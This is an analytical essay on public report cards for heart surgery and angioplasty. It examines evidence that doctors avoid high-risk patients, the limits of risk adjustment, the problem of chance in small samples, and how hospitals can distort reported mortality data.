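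The shift toward healthier bypass patients is still probably real, because a crude measure is more likely to hide a difference between states than to create one, and heart attack patients, measured the same way, showed no matching change. The claim that report cards caused the worse outcomes is weaker. It rests on two states, and the estimate would include the effects of any other change in their heart care during those years.

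The same data also suggest some improvement in how patients were matched to hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals in the two states did not become healthier, and heart attack patients there became sicker on average, so the harder cases may have been moving to the hospitals best equipped for them. After California's report cards came out, the expected mortality of patients at its high-mortality hospitals fell by about 25 percent while the statewide figure stayed level, apparently because sicker patients had surgery elsewhere. New York fits this pattern less well, because Cutler and colleagues found that its poorly rated hospitals lost relatively healthy patients.

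A statewide average can look harmless and still hide a loss for some groups of patients. Rachel Werner and colleagues found that after New York's report cards, the gap between white and black patients in the use of bypass surgery widened by 2 percentage points relative to other states, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points. Surgeons may have avoided black and Hispanic patients because they expected worse results than the risk model predicted. The gaps would also have widened if white patients had received more of the additional operations.

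### What doctors say they do

Many surgeons admit to turning patients down. In 1997, Burack and colleagues wrote to all 150 heart surgeons in New York, and 104 replied (*Public reporting of surgical mortality*, 1999). Sixty-two percent had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, primarily because of public reporting. A later review gives 67 percent, but the figure in the survey's abstract is 62. Yet 70 percent also said that their practice had not changed. These answers are consistent if most surgeons refused only a patient or two. If 62 percent of all 150 surgeons turned away one patient each, that would be 93 patients a year, about 0.6 percent of the state's bypass operations in the early 1990s but about 7 percent of the high-risk ones. Statewide averages could easily miss a change that small. In Pennsylvania, 63 percent of surgeons said they were less willing to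 operate on very ill patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists found it harder to find surgeons for them. Among doctors who perform angioplasty, 79 percent in an early New York survey said report cards influenced whether they offered it to high-risk patients. *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018) reports a later survey in New York and Massachusetts, in which 65 percent had turned patients down at least twice out of concern for their published results. Doctors who dislike report cards have some reason to exaggerate the harm, and none of these surveys show how many of the refused patients would have benefited.

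### Heart attacks and angioplasty

The evidence is stronger for angioplasty, where doctors also have a stronger incentive to avoid high-risk patients. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports that about 0.6 percent of patients die after a planned angioplasty, compared with more than 40 percent of those in cardiogenic shock. One shock patient therefore adds as many expected deaths to a doctor's record as about 67 planned cases. A quick procedure is also a shock patient's best chance of survival. Because these patients can't shop around for a better doctor, matching between patients and doctors is a less likely explanation for a refusal. The remaining explanations are that the doctor is avoiding risk or believes the procedure would be futile.

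An early comparison suggested that doctors avoided high-risk patients when results were published. Mauro Moscucci and colleagues found that 2.56 percent of angioplasty patients were in shock at eight hospitals in Michigan, which did not publish results, compared with 0.38 percent in New York, which did. But New York defined shock more strictly, which may account for some of the gap, and the study covered only patients who had the procedure.

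Karen Joynt and colleagues then compared heart attack patients on Medicare, whether or not they had angioplasty, in three states that published angioplasty results (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) and seven nearby states that did not. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012), 37.7 percent of patients in the reporting states had angioplasty, compared with 42.7 percent in the other seven. After adjustment, the odds of having angioplasty were 18 percent lower in the reporting states (odds ratio 0.82). They were 21 percent lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest (0.79) and 27 percent lower for those with STEMI, the most severe type of heart attack (0.73).

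Massachusetts started publishing outcomes partway through the study, so its angioplasty rates can be compared before and after. Before the change, 40.6 percent of its heart attack patients had angioplasty, about the same as the 41.8 percent in the non-reporting states. Afterward the figures were 41.1 and 45.6 percent. Overall, Massachusetts doctors kept treating about the same share of patients while doctors in the non-reporting states treated more. The gap opened most clearly for patients in shock or cardiac arrest.

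Overall mortality gives little sign that the untreated patients were worse off. It was 12.8 percent in the reporting states and 12.1 percent in the others, a difference that chance could explain. Joynt and colleagues acknowledged that doctors might have skipped procedures that were futile or unnecessary. Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting* reported that Moscucci also thought futility might explain part of the gap in treatment. Bypass surgery became more common as angioplasty became less common, so some patients got a different treatment instead of none.

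But futility doesn't explain the results for STEMI patients very well. Their mortality was 13.5 percent in the reporting states and 11.0 percent elsewhere, according to Medical Xpress' *Rates of procedures such as angioplasty lower in states with public reporting* (2012). An average that includes many milder heart attacks could hide a real harm in this group.

Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, found harm in the total as well. They studied 84,121 heart attack patients of all ages from 2005 to 2011, comparing New York and Massachusetts with six nearby states. The odds of angioplasty were again about 19 percent lower in the reporting states, and 42 percent lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest. The death figures resemble those of the invented hospital B:

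| Heart attack patients | Odds ratio for death in hospital, reporting vs. non-reporting states |
|---|---|
| Had angioplasty | 0.71 |
| Did not have angioplasty | 1.30 |
| All | 1.21 |

A report card would show only the top row, in which New York and Massachusetts look excellent. The bottom row is the one that matters for patients, and it shows 21 percent higher odds of death in those two states.

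It isn't obvious why Waldo and colleagues found higher overall mortality when Joynt and colleagues didn't. One possible reason is that Joynt's group counted deaths within 30 days, while Waldo's counted deaths in the hospital. A hospital that keeps its patients longer will record more in-hospital deaths, even if its care is just as good. The two studies also covered different age groups and somewhat different states. Both studies found that doctors in reporting states treated fewer of the sickest patients, but it is much less certain how many people died as a result.

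Studies of treated patients alone can't establish whether doctors avoid high-risk patients, however large the studies are. Matthew Cavender and colleagues analyzed 1.34 million angioplasties and found 20 percent lower odds of death in the reporting states, even though predicted risk was about the same. Among emergency patients, predicted risk was slightly higher in the reporting states, which counts against avoidance unless doctors there record illness more thoroughly. The lower death rates could come from better care or from choosing the patients most likely to survive within each risk group.

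Doctors can also avoid a case before they have to decide whether to perform angioplasty. They first need an angiogram, which shows where the arteries are blocked, and once they have found a blockage it is awkward not to treat it. Penn LDI's *Impact of Public Reporting of Cardiovascular Outcomes on a Non-Reported Procedure* describes a study of 50,000 people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital. Those in New York and Massachusetts were 16 percent less likely to have an angiogram, although the difference was not statistically significant and mortality was the same.

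### When New York stopped counting shock patients

In 2006 New York began leaving shock patients out of its published angioplasty results, first as a trial and from 2008 permanently. If doctors had been avoiding these patients to protect their scores, the exclusion should have led them to treat more.

James McCabe and colleagues compared shock patients in 2002–2005 with those in 2006–2012, and Zimmet gives their figures. In New York, the share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5 to 39.7 percent, and the share who died in the hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent. After adjustment, New York patients were 28 percent more likely to have the procedure in the later period, while the increase in the comparison states was 9 percent. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that the risk of death also fell faster in New York.

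The extra procedures can't account for the whole fall in deaths, however. The share of patients treated rose by 9.2 percentage points, so even if every additional patient would have died without angioplasty and survived with it, the death rate would have fallen by only 9.2 points. It fell by 11.6. Care for shock was improving in other states too. Doctors may also have started to diagnose shock in milder cases, since the diagnosis now kept a patient out of the published figures. There is some evidence of this kind of behavior, as shock patients in New York became more likely to have a test that could qualify them for the exclusion, even as doctors used the test less in heart attack patients generally.

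Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) cast more doubt on the effect of the rule in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*. They paired 1,063 shock patients in New York with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, where hospitals compare angioplasty results with each other but don't publish them.

| Share of shock patients who had angioplasty | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
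| 2002–2005 (New York counts shock) | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007 (trial exclusion) | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| 2008–2011 (permanent exclusion) | 40.7% | 57.8% |

Treatment rose by 9.6 points in New York and by 16.6 points in Michigan, where publication had not changed. These figures alone give no sign that New York's change in publication affected treatment.

The two studies reach different answers mainly because they use different comparisons. McCabe and colleagues pooled Michigan with California, New Jersey and Massachusetts. Including Massachusetts is problematic because it had also begun to publish angioplasty results. Its doctors may have been avoiding high-risk patients, which would make New York's increase look larger. Michigan alone is also an imperfect comparison, since any single state has its own peculiarities, and the margins of error on the two increases overlap. The exclusion probably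 persuaded some New York doctors to treat patients they would otherwise have refused, but the 9.2-point rise overstates how many.

Both research teams noticed that New York still treated fewer shock patients than other states after the change, and both suggested that its doctors still feared a bad result. The state's definition of shock was strict, so a doctor in a hurry couldn't always be sure that a patient would qualify. But the incentive may never have been the main cause of the gap, which persisted without it. Doctors in New York may just have been more conservative about angioplasty.

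In 2010 New York made a similar exception for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, but Wang and colleagues report that neither treatment nor mortality changed. Doctors may have held back because they thought treatment might be futile, since they often can't tell at first whether such a patient's brain will recover. If so, excluding these cases from the statistics would make no difference. Early treatment is known to help shock patients, so fear of a bad score better explains why doctors held back from treating them.

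### Counting everyone with the condition

Excluding a group of patients removes the penalty for treating them, but it also removes any public check on how well they do. Wang and colleagues suggest instead publishing death rates for everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had angioplasty. Medicare's published heart attack figures already work this way. A hospital then gains nothing by withholding a treatment that would have helped, because the patient's death counts either way. In the example above, the death rate would be 46 percent at hospital A and 52 percent at hospital B, which would correctly rank A ahead of B.

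This kind of count is a weaker measure of any one doctor, because a heart attack patient's survival also depends on the emergency room, the intensive care unit and the nurses. It works for judging a hospital but is not much use for deciding whether a particular cardiologist should keep a license. It also still requires risk adjustment.

Detecting avoidance also requires a list of everyone who had the condition. Such a list is fairly easy to compile for heart attacks, because nearly everyone who survives the first minutes reaches a hospital. But most bypass operations are planned, and nobody keeps a register of the people who might have been offered one. Dranove and colleagues used heart attack patients as a stand-in, but in 1994 those patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations on the elderly. For the other three-quarters, a surgeon's refusal may not appear in the data,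 which is a large part of why the argument over bypass surgery has gone on for thirty years.

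## How far risk adjustment makes comparisons fair

Many doctors who turn away very sick patients don't trust the risk model to adjust enough for how sick those patients are. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, call this distrust the root cause of risk avoidance. Explaining the model better might persuade these doctors to treat more of these patients if the distrust is mistaken, but if the model does adjust too little, doctors who treat them will get worse ratings than they deserve.

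### What a risk model can correct

A risk model adjusts well for a factor such as age, which hospitals record for everyone and which raises the risk of death by a similar proportion wherever the patient goes. But it cannot adjust for illness that nobody recorded. Two patients can have the same age, diagnosis and test results even though one is too frail to get out of a chair. If frail patients are spread evenly, the omission affects all hospitals about equally, but if they are concentrated at a few hospitals, those hospitals look worse than they are. In *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Massachusetts* (2015), the state's data center, Mass-DAC, acknowledges that its estimate for a hospital represents quality only if the model includes every important factor that affects both a patient's risk of death and which hospital the patient goes to.

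Risk adjustment can miss rare conditions even when hospitals record them. Analysts can't estimate how much a condition affects risk from a handful of patients, so they may leave it out of the model. Shahian and colleagues note that a model with few factors can predict deaths almost as well overall as one with many, yet still underestimate the risk of the few patients with an unusual and very dangerous condition. These patients have little effect on statewide results, but two or three of them in one year can unfairly worsen a surgeon's score.

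Adjusting for more factors can make estimates less precise. Spertus, Normand and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Hospital Performance After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Using Big Data*, estimated excess deaths after angioplasty at 24 Massachusetts hospitals, first with 11 factors that clinicians had chosen and then with 225 factors from the clinical registry and billing records. Two hospitals had unusually high mortality in both analyses, one only with 11 factors, and another only with 225. The longer list also made the confidence intervals 62 percent wider on average, because the data included only 188 deaths. With a short list, people may blame a hospital for its patients' illnesses, but with a long one, the estimate may be too imprecise to use.

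The hospitals in that study also had very different patients. Emergency and last-resort cases made up 15 percent of angioplasties at one hospital and 100 percent at another. No formula can show how a hospital that treats only emergencies would do with planned cases. Mass-DAC therefore warns against using its figures to compare two hospitals directly. Each figure compares a hospital's results with those the state as a whole would have achieved with the same patients, so two hospitals' figures are comparable only when their patients are similar. Unlike hospitals, AI systems can all be tested on the same cases.

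### Whether hard cases hurt a score

New York's registry allowed an early test of the doctors' complaint. Hannan (1997), in *Assessment of Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft-Surgery Performance in New-York*, examined 44,918 patients operated on by 87 surgeons at 31 hospitals from 1990 to 1992. Among the 3,281 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 7.5 percent, 15.88 percent died, compared with 1.96 percent of the rest. If the model had underestimated the risk of these patients, their risk-adjusted mortality would also have been higher, but it was slightly lower, at 2.94 percent compared with 3.02 percent.

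The results for individual providers also fit a fair model, because including high-risk patients helped about half of the providers and hurt about half. Fifteen of the 31 hospitals had a lower adjusted rate with these patients included than without them, and 41 of the 87 surgeons did at least as well with them included.

Two much larger studies found that hospitals with the sickest patients did better than predicted. Shahian and colleagues report that Englum's team sorted 1,002 hospitals by the average predicted risk of their 494,955 bypass patients. In the fifth of hospitals with the sickest patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.80. In *The impact of extreme-risk cases on hospitals' risk-adjusted percutaneous coronary intervention mortality* (2015), Sherwood, Brennan and colleagues did the same for 624,286 angioplasties at 1,168 hospitals. The ratio was 0.91 at the hospitals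 with the sickest patients and 1.10 at those with the healthiest. Both teams also simulated a "nightmare year" by giving each hospital several years' worth of its riskiest patients at once, and this did not hurt hospitals' ratings.

These ratios are reassuring, but they could reflect better care rather than a model that overestimates the risk of very sick patients, since difficult cases tend to go to the best teams. If the true mortality of those angioplasty hospitals was 20 percent below average for comparable patients, a ratio of 0.91 would mean that the model had underestimated their patients' risk. An average doctor who took the same patients would then look worse than average. Shahian and colleagues accept that either explanation could account for the pattern, and these studies don't show which is right.

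SCAI's *Hospital-Level Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Performance with Simulated Risk-Avoidance Strategies* (2021) describes a more direct test of avoidance. Ashwin Nathan's group took 742,293 angioplasties and removed those in the top 10 percent of predicted risk. Mortality rates fell at 883 hospitals and rose at 610, and no characteristic of a hospital or its patients predicted which would happen. The simulation shows that avoidance is an unreliable way to get a better rating. Nathan called it "irrational", which seems too strong, because a hospital that cared only about its score would have had a nearly 60 percent chance of improving it.

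### Why tests on treated patients can mislead

All of these studies cover only patients whom doctors agreed to treat, and a model can predict deaths accurately among those patients because doctors turn away high-risk ones. Suppose a large group of patients look identical in the records. Half are robust and have a 10 percent risk of dying from the operation. The other half are frail and have a 30 percent risk. Surgeons can see the frailty, but the registry doesn't record it. If nearly every surgeon refuses the frail patients, the data contain almost only robust ones, and the model assigns a risk of about 10 percent to everyone. Predicted deaths then closely match actual deaths.

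Suppose an average surgeon accepts both kinds of patient in equal numbers. The patients' true average risk is 20 percent, but the model still predicts 10 percent, so the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio is about 2. The surgeon looks twice as dangerous as colleagues with the same skill. How often this happens depends on how much doctors can see that the registry doesn't record, and we can't measure that from data on treated patients.

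Nathan, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of Hospitals When Assessing Disease-Based Mortality Compared With Procedural Mortality*, scored 625 hospitals on deaths among all heart attack patients, then again on deaths among only those who had angioplasty. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.53, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When hospitals were judged on angioplasty patients alone, 90 of the 208 in the best third for all patients fell to a lower third, and 92 of the 208 in the worst third moved up.

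Some of this reshuffling is chance, and some reflects care unrelated to angioplasty. Among heart attack patients in general, mortality was slightly higher on the angioplasty measure than on the measure covering everyone, but among those in shock or cardiac arrest it was slightly lower. Nathan and colleagues interpret the lower mortality as a possible sign that doctors were avoiding the worst cases.

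Doctors also act on what they believe about the model, whether or not they are right. In the survey of New York and Massachusetts cardiologists, nearly two-thirds admitted avoiding angioplasties that patients needed, and a similar number said colleagues had pressed them to do so, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018). Only 149 of the 456 cardiologists replied (HealthDay News, 2018), so those with strong feelings about report cards may be overrepresented.

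New York's decision to stop counting shock patients is another sign that doctors' beliefs matter. The new rule removed only 0.25 percent of angioplasties from the published results in its first three years. When Hannan and colleagues showed cardiologists their results with and without shock patients, many had better ratios for those patients than for their other cases, so the exclusion gave them little statistical protection. Shahian and colleagues think the rule reassured doctors out of proportion to the number of patients involved.

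Still, doctors whose reputations depend on whether they are labeled outliers have some reason to worry about the rules for shock patients. When Hannan's team recalculated New York's results under different rules for these patients, the overall results hardly changed, with correlations of 0.92 or higher. But between 10 and 15 percent of the doctors who were outliers under one rule were not outliers under another.

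### Massachusetts adds a missing factor

Massachusetts tried to earn doctors' trust by fixing its risk-adjustment model. After the state began reporting angioplasty deaths in 2003, the share of procedures done on patients in shock fell from 2.28 to 1.29 percent by 2005. Frederic Resnic and colleagues suspected a gradual shift from high-risk procedures with large benefits to low-risk ones with small benefits. Overall mortality after angioplasty also fell, from 1.71 to 1.56 percent, but this is weak evidence of better care if doctors achieved it by treating fewer patients in shock.

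Massachusetts cardiologists argued that the national registry form had no place to record some of the most dangerous conditions. Around the end of 2005, the state added a factor called "compassionate use" for patients who arrived in a coma, needed a machine or similar support to keep their blood circulating during the procedure, or were receiving CPR when it began.

Resnic, Normand and Piemonte (2011) tested whether the new factor improved predictions of death after percutaneous coronary intervention, using 5,588 admissions for shock or the most severe type of heart attack. Of these patients, 96 (1.7 percent) met the definition, and 69.8 percent of them died, compared with 4.5 percent of the rest. The 96 patients accounted for about a fifth of all deaths in the group.

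After adjustment for everything else in the model, compassionate use multiplied the odds of death by 27.3. For a patient whose other factors implied an 8 percent risk, the calculation is

odds without the factor = 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087

odds with the factor = 0.087 × 27.3 = 2.37

risk with the factor = 2.37 / (1 + 2.37) ≈ 70 percent

Before the change, treating a patient like this added at most about 0.08 to a hospital's expected deaths but had a 70% chance of adding one to its actual deaths. The doctors who complained about the old model were right about these patients.

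Yet the factor improved the model's overall accuracy only slightly. The chance that the model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.87 to 0.90. A model can therefore score very well on this measure while badly underestimating the risk of the patients doctors are most tempted to refuse.

By 2007 the share of procedures done on shock patients had risen to 1.7 percent, reversing about two-fifths of the decline since 2003. This is consistent with the idea that a fairer model makes doctors more willing to take hard cases, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one state without a comparison group. Doctors in Michigan, where reporting had not changed, also gave angioplasty to a larger share of their shock patients in those years.

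The new factor needs checking because it raises a hospital's expected deaths so much. In the 2013 fiscal year, a committee reviewed all 163 cases that hospitals had labeled compassionate use and accepted 81 percent. Under a separate procedure, hospitals can ask Massachusetts to remove a patient from the results if the patient's risk is not covered by any factor and angioplasty was the best or only chance of improving survival. Hospitals submitted 19 such cases that year, and the reviewers accepted fewer than 11. This procedure handles rare conditions without a statistical estimate, but a panel of experts must read each file.

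### When hospitals record the same illness differently

Adjustment can also create a difference that didn't exist. Suppose hospitals C and D each treat 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a serious second illness. At either hospital, the risk of death is 10 percent for patients with the illness and 2 percent for the others. Hospital C records every case of the illness, while Hospital D records only half.

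| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the second illness | 300 | 300 |
| Patients whose records mention it | 300 | 150 |
| Deaths | 44 | 44 |
| Crude death rate | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Expected deaths | 49.4 | 38.6 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.89 | 1.14 |

A model fitted to both hospitals' records assigns a 10 percent risk to patients with a recorded illness. It assigns 2.8 percent to everyone else, because that group includes the 150 sick patients whose illness hospital D left out. The model therefore predicts too many deaths at hospital C and too few at D. The two hospitals have identical patients, care and crude death rates, but D looks 28 percent worse than C after risk adjustment.

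In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009), Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues examined the ratios of observed to expected deaths that the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London calculated for English hospitals from routine records. They tested whether each risk factor had the same relationship with death at different hospitals. The relationship clearly differed for emergency admission and for the Charlson index, which scores a patient's other illnesses. Differences in how hospitals recorded illnesses and admitted patients were a credible explanation. For example, an emergency admission indicates less risk at a hospital that admits many mildly ill people through its emergency room. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that adjusting for these two factors could increase the bias it was meant to remove.

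Bottle, one of the Dr Foster researchers, later acknowledged problems with the mortality ratio but defended it as an inexpensive warning. It had helped to identify Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that became notorious for poor care, which is a good reason to investigate hospitals with high ratios. But one success doesn't show how often the ratio flags good hospitals or misses bad ones, and a credential would need a much more reliable measure.

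*Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), which describes England's next index, addressed a related question. It found little evidence that interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another, changed hospitals' relative results by much. This counts against the most alarming version of the criticism but doesn't settle the matter, because records alone can't show whether a hospital with few recorded illnesses has healthier patients or records their illnesses less thoroughly.

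Someone has to read the medical files to check the risk data that hospitals report, as Massachusetts does for angioplasty. *Impact of Independent Data Adjudication on Hospital-Specific Estimates of Risk-Adjusted Mortality* (Zelevinsky, Lovett and Normand, 2011) studied one year of these checks at 21 hospitals. Reviewers changed 201 of the 864 high-risk entries they examined, and decided that 97 of the 321 patients recorded as being in shock, or 30 percent, belonged in a less severe category. Correcting the data reduced the estimated variation between hospitals by a third. Despite the number of errors, hospitals' adjusted death rates stayed similar and no hospital became an outlier, though more came close.

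### Death rates for whole hospitals

The disputes are worse when one figure covers all of a hospital's patients. In 2008 Massachusetts commissioned a comparison of four commercial methods because it was looking for a measure to publish (Shahian, Wolf and Iezzoni 2010). Each company received the same records of 2.5 million discharges from the state's hospitals and calculated how many deaths to expect at each hospital.

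The companies counted different sets of patients, with one method using 95 percent of the discharges and another only 28 percent. Because of these choices, two methods produced average death rates of 4.0 and 5.9 percent, though the state's actual rate was 2.1 percent. The methods' predicted risks for individual patients also differed, with correlations of only 0.46 to 0.70. In 2006, one method classified 28 hospitals as having more deaths than expected, but at least one other method classified 12 of them as having fewer than expected.

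Nobody could tell which method was right, because there is no independent measure of a hospital's true quality to check them against. "It's really not clear who won," Lisa Iezzoni said, according to Harvard Medical School. The researchers told the state that they could recommend none of the four. Sharon-Lise Normand, another member of the team, thought the problem might be the idea of a hospital-wide death rate rather than any company's technique.

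Risk adjustment is much harder for hospital-wide death rates than for bypass surgery. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) point out that for many of the diagnoses in a hospital-wide rate, nobody has shown that better care leads to fewer deaths in the short term. Hospitals also treat different diseases, so the model has to compare, for example, a hospital that treats mostly cancer with one that treats mostly hip fractures. For bypass surgery, *Challenges in comparing risk-adjusted bypass surgery mortality* reports that four models applied to the same 3,654 Medicare patients at 28 hospitals were about equally good at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived.

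Even for bypass surgery, a hospital's rating depends a lot on who rates it. The CABG Public Reporting Working Group, in *Public reporting for coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (2023), compared the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' star ratings with the bypass ratings in *U.S. News & World Report* and found a correlation of 0.33. The stars were also only weakly correlated with Medicare's 30-day mortality (−0.27), with mortality tending to be lower at hospitals with more stars. These ratings measure somewhat different things, so they needn't agree closely. But an official who required hospitals to meet one of them to stay open would close different hospitals than an official who chose another.

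### Too few deaths to judge one surgeon

A perfect risk model would still leave the problem of chance. Take a surgeon who does 100 bypass operations in a year, with 2 expected deaths. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each possible number of deaths k:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the average number of deaths a surgeon would have over many such years. It is 2 for an average surgeon and 4 for a surgeon with twice the true risk. A rule that flags everyone with 5 or more deaths in a year would flag about 5 percent of average surgeons and only about 37 percent of those with twice the risk. In about one year in four, a surgeon with twice the risk would have 2 deaths or fewer and look average or better.

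Epstein's fear of labeling the wrong surgeons was well founded, because many of the flagged surgeons will have normal risk. Suppose that 10 of a state's 100 surgeons have double the normal risk and the other 90 are average. The rule flags about 4 of the 10 and about 5 of the 90, so more than half of the surgeons it flags are average. Raising the limit to 7 deaths nearly eliminates the false alarms but reduces the chance of catching a surgeon with double the risk to 11 percent.

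Angioplasty outcomes are even harder to judge because the procedure is safer. In Massachusetts in the 2014 fiscal year, the death rate was 0.40 percent for patients who were neither in shock nor having the most severe type of heart attack. At that rate, a cardiologist would need to treat 500 such patients before 2 deaths were expected. Fierce Healthcare's *Public mortality rates identify extreme performers* reports that in a study of 351 cardiologists at 48 New York hospitals between 1998 and 2007, death rates after nonemergency procedures identified only the very best and very worst cardiologists. This also complicates the case for leaving out high-risk patients, because their deaths help distinguish good doctors from bad ones.

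### Pooling years and shrinking estimates

The simplest remedy is to wait for more data. The table below shows the same calculation for one, three and five years of operations, with the limit set each time to flag about 5 percent of average surgeons.

| Years of data | Expected deaths | Deaths needed for a flag | Chance of flagging an average surgeon | Chance of flagging a surgeon with twice the risk |
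|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

Five years of data provide a reasonably good test, but a dangerous surgeon could operate on 500 people before the results were available. Old data can also be unfair to a surgeon who has since improved. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons compromises by pooling three years of data. To get more information from those years, it combines five common heart operations and counts serious complications as well as deaths. Its score for individual surgeons has a reliability of 0.81.

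Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between surgeons:

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences between scores are luck, to 1, where none are. Suppose the average death rate is 2 percent and surgeons' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. One year of 100 operations then gives a reliability of only 0.2, and a surgeon needs 400 operations to reach 0.5. The society generally requires at least 0.5 before it publishes a score, even though this leaves many providers without one.

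Shrinkage uses the same figure to produce a more cautious estimate. The analyst moves each surgeon's rate toward the average, and moves it further when the surgeon has done fewer operations:

estimate = reliability × surgeon's own rate + (1 − reliability) × average rate

A surgeon who lost 5 of 100 patients has a raw rate of 5 percent. With a reliability of 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6 percent. If the surgeon had lost 15 of 300 patients, the raw rate would be the same, but the reliability would be 0.43 and the estimate 3.3 percent. Massachusetts calculates such estimates for hospitals with a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between hospitals and the effects of the risk factors together. Shahian and colleagues recommended such models in 2001 because existing methods made report cards look more precise than they were.

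Massachusetts also checks for hospitals that distort their own benchmark. A large hospital with many deaths raises the number of deaths that the model expects at every hospital, including that one. Mass-DAC therefore removes each hospital in turn, refits the model to the others, and predicts how many of the removed hospital's patients would have died at a typical competitor. It calls the removed hospital an outlier if the actual number of deaths would have a probability of 1 percent or less at such a competitor.

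Shrinkage gives better estimates on average and protects surgeons from a single unlucky year, but it also protects bad surgeons who rarely operate. It moves their rates the most toward the average, even when their results are poor. If surgeons who do few operations tend to be worse than others, as many studies of heart surgery have found, moving their rates toward the average of all surgeons tends to make them look better than they are. An estimate near the average may only mean that there is too little evidence to judge the surgeon.

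Some statisticians and surgeons would rather not judge individual surgeons. Shahian and colleagues recommended in 2011 that reports generally cover whole surgical programs, partly because programs do more operations and partly because a patient's survival depends on the whole team. A single death also affects a program's score less than a surgeon's, which should make it easier for surgeons to accept dangerous cases. But one poor surgeon in a large, good program may barely affect its death rate, so the program needs to monitor its own surgeons.

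## Manipulation of the reported data

Most surgeons and many hospitals have only a handful of deaths a year, so changing a few records can change a score a lot. A hospital can improve its score without improving care in four main ways. It can record patients as sicker than they are (upcoding), leave a patient who died out of the registry, move that patient into a category that the state excludes from the results, or shift the death past the end of the period in which deaths count.

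### What each method gains

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 6 deaths in a year against 5.0 expected, a ratio of 1.20. If it codes 30 more patients as having a condition that adds 2 percentage points to each one's predicted risk, expected deaths rise by 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, and the ratio falls to 6 / 5.6, or 1.07. The other methods require only one of the six patients who died, who in this example had a predicted risk of 20 percent.

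| What the hospital does | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 6 | 5.0 | 1.20 | |
| Upcodes 30 patients | 6 | 5.6 | 1.07 | Medical charts |
| Leaves out one patient who died | 5 | 4.8 | 1.04 | Operating-room logs, billing records |
| Moves that patient into an excluded category | 5 | 4.8 | 1.04 | The patient's chart |
| Delays that patient's death past the cutoff | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | Death registries |

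Upcoding takes the most work for the smallest gain, but it is also the hardest manipulation to prove, because each of the 30 entries may be a matter of opinion, unlike whether a patient is in the registry.

Upcoding also makes honest hospitals look worse by comparison, as hospital C's fuller records did to hospital D in the earlier example. If all hospitals exaggerated a condition equally, the risk model would give it less weight and no hospital would gain.

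### New York's risk factors from 1989 to 1991

Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report cards on cardiac surgeons*, noticed that New York's bypass patients seemed to become much sicker in the registry's first years. Shahian and colleagues give their figures:

| Share of patients recorded with | 1989 | 1991 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% | 7-fold |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% | 4.5-fold |
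| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% | 2.5-fold |
| Unstable chest pain | 14.9% | 21.8% | 1.5-fold |
| Weak pumping of the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% | 1.2-fold |

Patients' health doesn't change that fast, so most of the increase must come from changes in how hospitals recorded it. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were upcoding to raise their expected deaths. State officials replied that the increase came largely from new definitions of the risk factors. They also said that hospitals had recorded too little illness in 1989, that the state had found and corrected this, and that the percentages leveled off afterward.

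The figures alone fit both accounts. The smallest increase was in weak pumping of the heart, which doctors measure as a percentage, and some of the largest were in conditions that leave more room for judgment. Those conditions are the easiest to exaggerate, but their definitions are also the most likely to need revision.

Rereading the 1989 charts under the 1991 definitions would give better evidence. If the state is right, the old charts should show nearly as much illness as the new ones. The timing of the increase would also help, because a new definition should produce a jump at every hospital on the date it takes effect, while upcoding should grow unevenly and be worst at hospitals with poor scores. A third test is whether the patients newly recorded as having kidney failure die about as often as those recorded earlier. They should if hospitals had simply overlooked many cases in 1989.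 They should die less often if hospitals were adding healthy patients, although a looser definition would have the same effect.

Surgeons' fear of seeing their own names in print can't explain much of the increase. The state did not plan to publish surgeons' names. According to Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), the newspaper *Newsday* won a lawsuit for the surgeons' figures and printed them in December 1991, when the increase was almost complete. Hospitals, however, had known since 1990 that the state would publish their results.

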